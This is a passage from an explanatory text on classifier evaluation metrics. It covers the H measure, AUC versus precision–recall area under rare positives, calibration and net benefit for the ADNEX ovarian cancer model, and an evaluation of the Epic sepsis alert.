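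The H measure remains in use as an alternative to AUC. The R package *hmeasure* calculates it alongside AUC and the Gini coefficient. The package's guide, Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams (2024), *Measuring classification performance*, compares two classifiers on 221 people, 74 of whom have diabetes. Linear discriminant analysis makes 49 errors and a nearest-neighbour method makes 50, so their accuracy is almost the same. Under the revised standard, H is 0.48 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.37 for the nearest-neighbour method. When the weights peak at equal costs, the values are 0.44 and 0.35. Here the arbitrary choice of weights changes the values but not the ranking. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, includes the H measure among its metrics. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) praises it for ranking models consistently with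 their total cost, but still gives Beta(2,2) as the default.

Flores and colleagues agree with Hand that AUC is unsuitable when each decision is independent of the others, but they argue that practitioners can't easily say how widely a beta distribution should spread. They instead ask practitioners for the lowest and highest plausible cost shares and average the loss evenly between them, treating the model's scores as probabilities. In their example, guidelines put the predicted-risk threshold for preventive breast cancer treatment between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models compared, the one adjusted for a 2% threshold had the lowest loss over that range, although its AUC of 0.591 was the third highest.

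## Rare positives and the choice between AUC and the precision–recall curve

AUC does not change with prevalence, which Hand counted against it. A much more common objection, based on the same fact, is that AUC looks misleadingly good when positives are rare, and that researchers should then use AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, warn that AUC can be "deceptive under severe class imbalance", and *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for detecting rare cases such as card fraud, makes the same claim. The arithmetic behind the objection is sound, but it does not show that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare.

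### Precision at one operating point

Suppose a detector flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. The table shows what happens when it scores 100,000 items at three prevalences:

| Prevalence | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

As a yes/no rule, this detector has an AUC of 0.925 in every row, but in the last row staff would check about 56 flagged items for each positive they found.

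Precision follows from prevalence and the operating point:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / false positive rate]

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a positive is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a negative. At a prevalence of 0.1% there are 999 negatives for each positive, so the odds that a flagged item is positive are only 18 to 999, a precision of 1.8%. Raising precision to 50% at the same sensitivity would require reducing the false positive rate to 0.09%, but this would raise the AUC only from 0.925 to 0.950.

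### The precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall), with one point for each threshold, as in the ROC curve. A good model's curve stays close to the top right corner. If the scores are random, precision equals the prevalence at every threshold, so the curve is a horizontal line at that height. The baseline for the area under the curve (AUPRC) is therefore the prevalence, whereas random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence.

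Most software estimates AUPRC by average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the sensitivity gained there. For the bank's fraud model at thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives:

0.4 × 0.267 + 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.14

The same model has an AUC of 0.926. Its AUPRC of 0.14 is 14 times what random scores would achieve at a prevalence of 1%, though it looks poor beside the AUC.

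Much of the case for the precision–recall curve goes back to Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. They compared two algorithms on a cancer detection dataset in which negatives greatly outnumbered positives. The ROC curves looked similar and nearly ideal, but the precision–recall curves showed that both algorithms had much room for improvement and that one was clearly better. They explained that when there are very many negatives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate but greatly changes precision.

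They also proved that, for a fixed number of positives and negatives, the points on a model's ROC curve and its precision–recall curve correspond one to one, except where sensitivity is zero. One model's ROC curve dominates another's if and only if its precision–recall curve does too. AUC and AUPRC can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if the models' curves cross.

When the curves do cross, the disagreement can be extreme. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which one model has an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first model ranks more than half of the positives very high. Provost and Fawcett's models Ra and Rb show the same effect. Ra puts 40% of the positives at the top of its list and Rb puts 40% of the negatives at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. With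 50 positives, and the random parts evenly mixed, the areas are:

| Model | AUC | AUPRC with 50 negatives | AUPRC with 4,950 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Rb | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

AUPRC favours Ra at both prevalences, and far more strongly when positives are rare.

Precision–recall curves also need more care than ROC curves, because joining their points with straight lines overstates performance. Davis and Goadrich's worst case is a curve with a single observed point, at a sensitivity of 0.02 and a precision of 1, in a dataset of 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Joining this point to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

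### Two classifiers with the same AUC

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers with an AUC of 0.8, one of which placed more of its positives at the very top of the ranking. They tested both with 1,000 positives, first against 1,000 negatives and then against 10,000. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the classifier weaker at the top had a false positive rate of 0.16. Its 500 true positives came with 160 false positives in the first test and 1,600 in the second, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC curves were the same in both tests, but the precision–recall curves changed and showed the other classifier's advantage at the top.

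They then tested how well five programs find the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. Four were built for this task. The fifth, RNAfold, predicts how RNA molecules fold and served as a baseline. The first test set had 819 positives and 11,060 negatives, a prevalence of 6.9%. The second, from a worm genome, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%.

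| Program | AUC, first set | AUC, second set | AUPRC, first set | AUPRC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |

On the second set, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, but its precision was very low at every sensitivity. MiRFinder could reach about 25% precision at about 25% sensitivity. A laboratory that could test only a hundred or so candidates would therefore find far more true positives with MiRFinder, despite its lower AUC.

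The rarity of the positives only partly explains the low AUPRCs. Four of the five AUCs also fell sharply between the two sets, which rarity alone would not cause, so the second set was probably harder for those programs too.

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision–recall plot as a visual tool. *VAE-Inf* cites them for a different claim, that the area under the precision–recall curve is the more informative number. The plot shows how precision changes with sensitivity, while the area combines precision at all sensitivities into one number, with a fixed weight for each.

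### Adding negatives

Whether rare positives inflate AUC depends on how the negatives score. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, increased the number of negatives in two ways. When they drew the extra negatives at random from the existing ones, AUC stayed the same and AUPRC fell. When they added only negatives that scored lower than the positives, AUC rose and AUPRC stayed the same.

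The bank's fraud model shows how large both effects can be. Suppose the bank adds 8,910 honest payments to the original 990, so that prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%:

| Honest payments added | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.14 |
| 8,910 typical payments | 0.926 | 0.018 |
| 8,910 payments that score below every fraud | 0.993 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the AUC is close to perfect, although an investigator working down the list would do the same work as before. The real risk with AUC is that easy negatives inflate it in this way, and a researcher can cause this by padding a test set with cases that nobody would mistake for positives. In the middle row, the AUPRC falls by almost nine tenths, although the model separates frauds from honest payments as well as it did before. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC, dividing by it and rescaling, but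 none of these removed its effect, so AUPRCs from datasets with different prevalences are not comparable.

They also examined a case in which AUPRC seemed to show an improvement that AUC did not. A recent model for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target had an AUC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.74, against 0.87 and 0.65 for a simple baseline. Resampling the data to equal classes left the AUCs the same, so class imbalance could not have hidden the improvement. The gain was mainly at the top of the ranking, and a rescaled AUC covering only false positive rates up to 0.1 showed an advantage of 0.07.

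### How the two areas weigh mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, expressed both areas as averages over the positives. Use each positive's score in turn as the threshold t, and let FPR(t) be the false positive rate there:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t]

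The first formula also appeared in Hand's derivation. The second holds because the fraction in square brackets, multiplied by 1 − prevalence, is the share of flagged items that are negative, and precision is 1 minus that share. Apart from the prevalence, which is the same for every model tested on the same data, the formulas differ only in that the second divides by the share of items flagged. That share is small at the top of the ranking, so false positives there reduce AUPRC much more than false positives further down.

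McDermott and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a positive with the negative immediately above it. The swap puts one more positive–negative pair in the right order, so AUC rises by 1 divided by the number of such pairs, wherever in the ranking the swap takes place. With 10 frauds and 990 honest payments, the increase is 1/9,900, or about 0.0001.

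The gain in AUPRC from a swap depends on its position in the ranking. If an honest payment is first and a fraud second, swapping them raises the precision at that fraud from 1/2 to 1, and average precision over the 10 frauds rises by 0.05. If the last fraud is in position 501, just behind an honest payment, swapping them raises the precision there from 10/501 to 10/500, and average precision rises by 0.000004. The first swap raises average precision about 12,500 times as much as the second.

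McDermott and colleagues state that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking always raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down, but there are exceptions. In a list with four negatives at the top, then four positives, one negative and one positive, swapping items 4 and 5 raises average precision by 0.010, while swapping items 9 and 10 raises it by 0.011. Such exceptions need a dense run of positives between the two mistakes, so they should be uncommon when positives are rare.

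### Groups with different prevalences

The extra weight AUPRC gives to the highest scores could also make it unfair between groups of people. If positives are more common in one group, a calibrated model will give that group most of the highest scores, so the swaps that raise AUPRC most will usually be within that group. McDermott and colleagues prove this for the limiting case where the model is perfectly calibrated for the lower-prevalence group and that group's prevalence approaches zero.

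They tested the idea on simulated scores for two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly made whichever single swap most raised the measure being optimised, either AUC or AUPRC. In the other, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best result. When they optimised AUC, both groups improved together. When they optimised AUPRC, the group with more positives improved much more, and in the shuffling version the other group's AUC fell. But each group had only 200 items in the first version and 100 in the second, so the 1% group's AUC depended on the positions of about two positives in the first and about one in the second.

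The test on real data was closer to how developers choose models. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets common in fairness research and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether the models with the highest overall AUPRC also had the largest AUC gaps in favour of the higher-prevalence group. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where prevalences differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUC did. The size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence. However, the effect was mild, and no real dataset had a prevalence ratio near the simulation's 5 to 1. The experiments therefore support a warning about choosing models by AUPRC when groups have very different prevalences, but provide little evidence about groups with similar ones.

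### The origin of the claim

McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUC when classes are imbalanced. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common wrong citation, in 144 papers, was to Davis and Goadrich, who argued that precision–recall curves are more informative on skewed data but did not claim that the area under them is a better measure than AUC.

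Many of the 424 papers may have repeated the claim from one another instead of testing it. This history makes the claim's popularity weaker evidence for it, but does not show that it is false.

### A dialysis model with an AUC of 0.93

Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, used records of 17,018 patients with COVID-19 from 41 Brazilian hospitals to predict who would need dialysis. Of these patients, 9.5% needed it. The model's AUC was 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 it identified only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis. Ventura and colleagues concluded that AUC can hide poor detection of the rare class.

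Their results at other thresholds suggest a different explanation:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.966 | 0.539 |
| 0.2 | 0.701 | 0.910 | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.400 |

For every 1,000 patients, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would find about 44 more of the 95 who need dialysis and cause about 89 more false alarms. Two false alarms for each extra patient found may well be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to plan an early transfer to a hospital with dialysis machines. The low sensitivity came mainly from the threshold, and the model had ranked most of the patients who needed dialysis high, as its AUC indicated.

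Ventura and colleagues also describe the model's precision–recall curve for dialysis as close to random because it approaches the diagonal. But on a precision–recall graph, random scores produce a horizontal line, here at a precision of 0.095. At a sensitivity of 0.837, the model's precision is more than four times that baseline.

In another test, they removed many of the survivors from the training data of a model for predicting death. The F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.345, while AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.809, which they consider a modest reduction. But this fall in AUC means that the share of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%. AUC therefore reflected the damage, although the change looks smaller on its scale.

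The study shows that a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs more than its AUC. A doctor who saw only the AUC of 0.928 would not know that the default threshold misses nearly two thirds of the patients who need dialysis.

### Which errors matter

Medical guidance is divided on which curve to use when positives are rare. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*, Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues (2025) consider the ROC curve less useful when classes are imbalanced and prefer the precision–recall curve, because neither precision nor sensitivity counts true negatives. They also say that AUC becomes less reliable as imbalance grows, but this is due to the small number of positives, as with the bank's ten frauds, rather than the imbalance itself.

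Ben Van Calster and colleagues take the opposite view in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because AUC measures only how well a model separates the two classes and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. They argue that AUPRC is lower than AUC for rare positives because it measures something else. They also consider it a fault that AUPRC ignores true negatives, since sparing healthy people from treatment matters in medicine. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUC among the measures essential to report, together with a measure of clinical usefulness.

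The two sides make different recommendations, but neither disputes that precision falls as positives become rarer or that AUC does not show this. Isaksen and colleagues advise against reporting any area under a curve by itself, and Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough to prove that a model is useful, whether positives are rare or common.

The choice between AUC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter most, not on prevalence alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for choosing a few molecules to put through expensive tests, because only the top of the ranking matters there. Ra would be the better model for this purpose, and it has the higher AUPRC. In early cancer screening, the worst mistake is giving a low score to a patient with cancer. Positives are just as rare, but Rb is better here, even though its AUPRC is 0.02 and Ra's is 0.42. With 50 positives and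 4,950 negatives, a clinic using Rb could find every positive by examining 3,020 people, while one using Ra would have to examine nearly all 5,000.

AUC would not identify the better model in either case, since both models score 0.70. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for screening because it gives mistakes at low scores more relative weight than AUPRC does, but it still gives them no more weight than mistakes at high scores. A screening clinic would do better to compare the models' specificity at the sensitivity it needs.

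A precision–recall curve also shows the precision a user can expect only if the test data have the same prevalence as the cases the model will be used on. Researchers often collect equal numbers of positives and negatives. The detector with 90% sensitivity would then have a precision of 95% on the test, but 1.8% in a population where one item in a thousand is positive. A user who knows the real prevalence can calculate the 1.8% from the ROC point with the odds formula, but not from an AUPRC.

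## An ovarian cancer model and the difference between ranking and usefulness

Doctors use ADNEX, a statistical model, before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its nine inputs include the woman's age, the level of a blood marker called CA125 and several features of the tumour on ultrasound. A high probability favours advanced surgery by cancer specialists, and a low one favours conservative surgery.

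Van Calster and colleagues use the ovarian cancer model ADNEX as the worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The test data cover 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The model's developers had used data from 5,909 patients recruited earlier. Of the women in the test data, 434 had malignant tumours, a prevalence of 49%. The AUC was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93).

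Good ranking is not enough for a surgeon, who has to decide whether each woman's own risk justifies the larger operation.

### Calibration

Suppose someone divides every ADNEX probability by 100, so that a predicted risk of 90% becomes 0.9%. The order of the women stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.91. But no woman now has a predicted risk above 1%, and a surgeon who believed these predictions would recommend advanced surgery to none of them, including the 434 with cancer. AUC does not measure calibration, so a model can have a high AUC and still give useless probabilities. Conversely, a model that gave all 894 women a risk of 49% would be right on average but have an AUC of 0.5.

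ADNEX itself was imperfectly calibrated in these women. Its probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 occurred, a ratio of 1.23. A calibration plot shows at which predicted risks such errors occur. It plots the observed share of patients with the disease against the predicted risk, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smooth curve. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model understated the risk at nearly every level. Single-number summaries of the plot usually average the size of the gaps between the curve and the diagonal, which hides whether the model overstates or understates risk.

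Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on its predictions. This roughly doubled each woman's predicted odds of cancer, so a predicted risk of 10% became about 20%. The AUC stayed at 0.911.

### Thresholds from harms

As in Hand's derivation, the best threshold follows from the relative cost of the two errors. If B is the benefit of advanced surgery for a woman with cancer and H is the harm of it for a woman with a benign tumour, the threshold t is given by:

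t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B)

Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10% for ADNEX. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so using this threshold means treating the benefit of finding one cancer as equal to the harm of nine unneeded advanced operations. Clinicians from several countries discussed the threshold and arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. At 5% a surgeon accepts up to 19 unneeded operations for each cancer found, and at 40% up to three for every two cancers found.

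Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how the harms might be estimated for ADNEX. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer goes undetected, 15% for one whose cancer is found, and 5% for one who has an unneeded operation. The benefit of finding a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of an unneeded operation is 5, which gives a threshold of 5/(80 + 5), or about 6%.

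The same model can need different thresholds for different decisions. Wynants and colleagues point out that a doctor would require a higher risk before recommending invasive surgery than before ordering a scan, and that false positives do more harm when waiting lists are long because they delay patients who need treatment. Better treatment lowers the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

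These calculations require calibrated probabilities. When ADNEX's uncorrected prediction was 10%, the actual risk was about 20%, so a surgeon using that threshold was in effect accepting only about four unneeded operations for each cancer among the borderline patients.

### The Youden index

Many researchers instead let the data choose the threshold. A popular rule is to pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index:

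Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is the measure that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. It always favours the same cut-off as balanced accuracy, so it also implicitly treats one missed case as equal to (1 − prevalence) / prevalence false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that this ratio changes from one population to another, and finds it hard to imagine an oncologist judging a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

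For the 894 women, choosing the threshold that maximizes the Youden index would treat a missed cancer as being as bad as about 1.06 unneeded operations, whereas the 10% threshold implies that it is as bad as nine. If the model is calibrated, the Youden index is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence. Here that threshold would be 49%, which is higher than any the clinicians considered reasonable.

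In an earlier set of ADNEX data reported by Wynants and colleagues, 41% of the women had cancer, and the Youden index was higher at a threshold of 31% (0.73) than at 10% (0.67). Raising the threshold from 10% to 31% would spare about 89 women in every 1,000 an unneeded operation but miss 37 more cancers. That is 2.4 operations avoided for each extra missed cancer, too few for a surgeon who would accept nine unneeded operations to find one cancer.

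Smits thinks the index can still suit a health system that screens for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment and a missed case is much worse. Early in a test's development, when nobody knows the costs or the prevalence, Smits sees no need for a cut-off and recommends a measure such as AUC.

### Net benefit at a threshold of 10%

Net benefit applies the harm ratio directly to the counts of true and false positives among N patients:

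net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women at this threshold, of whom 414 had cancer. It missed 20 cancers and correctly left 296 women unflagged. A model also has to beat the two policies that need no model:

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Calculation | Net benefit |
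|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX at 10% | 414 | 164 | (414 − 164/9) / 894 | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | (434 − 460/9) / 894 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.443 is equivalent to finding 443 cancers per 1,000 women with no unnecessary operations. The maximum is the prevalence, here 0.485. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the model would flag no one and its net benefit would fall to zero, far below that of operating on everyone.

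ADNEX has a net benefit 0.014 higher than advanced surgery for everyone, equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women. The gain is easier to judge as operations avoided. Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women an unneeded operation but misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine unneeded operations, the net gain is 296 − 180 = 116 operations avoided, or about 13 per 100 women. Using the model mainly requires a safe ultrasound examination, so this gain is probably worthwhile.

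A model with a lower AUC can bring a larger gain. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a high-grade tumour. The usual practice is to biopsy them all. At a threshold of 10%, a prediction model with an AUC of 0.79 would avoid the equivalent of about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing a high-grade cancer. This is three times the gain from ADNEX, mostly because only one in ten of these men needs the biopsy, whereas about half of the women in the ADNEX data needed advanced surgery.

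The size of a difference in net benefit depends on its unit. *Decision curve analysis revisited* objects that the measure changes if researchers swap which outcome they count as the event. Its example compares a test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity with one that has 99% for both, at a prevalence of 50%. At a threshold of 10%, the better test's advantage is 0.05 when the unit is a true positive and 0.45 when it is a true negative. The second figure is the first multiplied by nine, so both versions favour the same test. The objection is a reason to state the unit, as with the 14 cancers and 13 operations above, but it does not affect the choice between models.

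### Decision curves

A surgeon with a threshold of 5% and one with a threshold of 40% need different net benefits. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each of the two default policies. The table gives points on such a curve, calculated from the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report for the earlier ADNEX data:

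| Threshold | Unneeded operations accepted per cancer | Net benefit, ADNEX | Net benefit, surgery for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15.7 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 41% | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Operating on no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold, while the net benefit of operating on everyone reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. ADNEX has a higher net benefit than both policies throughout, but its advantage is small at a threshold of 6%, because surgeons that worried about cancer would operate on most women anyway. In the newer data on 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues also found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

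Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. Below a threshold of 2% or 3%, giving everyone a biopsy has a slightly higher net benefit than using their prostate model. They consider such a low threshold implausible for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, though it might be reasonable for a skin biopsy.

Decision curves also avoid Hand's objection to AUC, because at each threshold they weight misses and false alarms the same way for every model. Nobody has to choose a distribution of weightings to average over. But if two models' curves cross within the reasonable range of thresholds, there may be no single best model.

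Statisticians disagree about whether to report uncertainty in net benefit. At a 10% risk threshold, the 95% interval for ADNEX runs from 0.41 to 0.48, which includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating on everyone. Vickers and colleagues argue that this should not decide whether to use the model. They give the example of someone choosing between two bus routes with average times of 30 and 35 minutes, who should take the faster one even if the difference is not statistically significant. They accept that an interval can help to show whether more research is needed.

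Some models inform more than a single yes/no decision. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends net benefit to a continuum of decisions.

### Proper measures

A measure is proper if, on average, no set of predictions can score better than the true probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A strictly proper measure is at its best only for the true probabilities. The Brier score is an example.
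- A semi-proper measure is at its best for the true probabilities, but other predictions can tie with them. AUC is semi-proper, since dividing by 100 changes nothing. So is net benefit, because only errors that move a patient across the threshold affect it.
- An improper measure can give wrong probabilities a better score than the true ones. Accuracy is improper at nearly every threshold.

Accuracy can be higher for a model that leads to worse decisions. If a patient has a 20% risk and the doctor's treatment threshold is 10%, the doctor should treat, but calling this patient positive will be wrong four times out of five. A model that understated the risk as 5% would have higher accuracy, but it would lead the doctor to withhold treatment. Accuracy is semi-proper only when the threshold is 50%, where a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. The Youden index and balanced accuracy are semi-proper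 when the threshold equals the prevalence, but few medical decisions have either threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people whose true risks they knew. About 30% of the people had the disease, and the threshold for flagging someone was a predicted risk of 10%. One distorted model divided every true risk below 50% by 10 and pushed the others close to 100%, so it flagged only people whose true risk was at least 50%.

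| Measure | True probabilities | Distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.231 | 0.096 |

Treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.227, so a doctor would do much better with no model than with the distorted one, even though the distorted model's accuracy is far higher. Using the true probabilities gives only a slightly higher net benefit than treating everyone, because few people in the simulation had a risk below 10%.

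Recalibrating ADNEX produced the same conflict in real patients. Its probabilities improved, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.794 to 0.691. The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers and led to about 105 more unneeded operations, so it made 92 more mistakes overall. That is about eight unneeded operations for each extra cancer found, just under the nine considered acceptable at that threshold, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

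The tiny rise also shows that ADNEX's poor calibration did little harm at this threshold. Calibration matters even less if a team can reset the cut-off using its own patients. With the harm ratio fixed at nine to one, expected cost was lowest at a cut-off of 6% for the original model and 15% for the corrected one, and that lowest cost was the same for both. The fact that AUC doesn't measure calibration is therefore a less serious problem for a team with enough local data to choose its own cut-off than for a doctor who uses the model's probability directly.

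### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues assess their 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors explicitly. Seventeen meet both requirements, including AUC and net benefit. AUPRC and the partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve, fail the second because they account for those harms indirectly.

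They recommend reporting four things for any model meant to support medical decisions:

- The AUC shows whether the model ranks patients well or needs better predictors.
- A calibration plot shows whether the probabilities can be taken at face value in the population tested.
- Net benefit, with a decision curve, shows whether using the model leads to better decisions than the default policies or a rival model.
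- A plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome shows how the model spreads its patients. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the malignant ones were spread more widely over moderate and high values.

Sensitivity and specificity can also be reported, but only together. The Brier score can help in choosing between models, but it does not include a decision threshold. For this reason, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* compares tests and models by net benefit.

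Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the prediction then looks accurate.

### Labels such as "good" and "excellent"

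Many papers skip these questions and attach a word to the AUC, but the word varies from paper to paper. *Preoperative Prediction of Intraoperative Transfusion in Pediatric Craniosynostosis Surgery*, a study of skull operations in children, calls an AUC of 0.75 "moderate". *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates* calls the same value "good", and chooses its threshold mainly by the Youden index. On published scales, 0.75 is also "fair" or "acceptable". An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on one scale and "acceptable" on another.

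White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found no clear origin or scientific basis for these cut-offs. They suspected that researchers were aiming for the cut-offs anyway, so they extracted 306,888 AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical research, and counted how many fell in each interval of 0.01. If researchers were not aiming for the cut-offs, the counts should rise and fall smoothly. Instead, there were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, a discrepancy of thousands of results. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract.

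Researchers can get an AUC to reach a threshold by, for example, trying many models and reporting the best, removing patients who are hard to predict, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Journals could produce a similar pattern by rejecting papers with lower values. White and colleagues therefore checked *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar excess. This suggests the excess comes from authors, though some may not be submitting disappointing results. We can't tell from the counts which studies are affected or how much their AUCs are inflated.

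A difference of 0.01 rarely matters in itself. The standard error for the 109 CT scans was 0.032, so a study of that size could not distinguish an AUC of 0.79 from one of 0.81. The same choices may inflate an AUC by much more than 0.01, which is the greater concern. White and colleagues think this inflation probably explains part of the drop in performance when other researchers test a published model on new patients.

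## A hospital sepsis alert whose AUC depended on how it was measured

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital record software company Epic Systems, uses each adult patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

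Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. In pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient without sepsis scored higher 37% of the time at Michigan, compared with 17% to 24% by Epic's figures.

### The alert at a score of 6

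Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the Michigan stays, or 6.6%. The researchers counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Each measure answers a different question for the hospital:

- Sensitivity is 843/2,552, or 33%. Two thirds of the patients with sepsis never set off the alert, so staff can't treat its silence as reassurance.
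- Specificity is 29,775/35,903, or 83%. The other 17% of patients without sepsis set off the alert, and they outnumber the true cases by seven to one.
- Precision is 843/6,971, or 12%. Staff would check about eight patients for each case of sepsis.
- Accuracy is 30,618/38,455, or 80%. Never alerting would have an accuracy of 93%, for the same reason that flagging no payments looked best for the bank.

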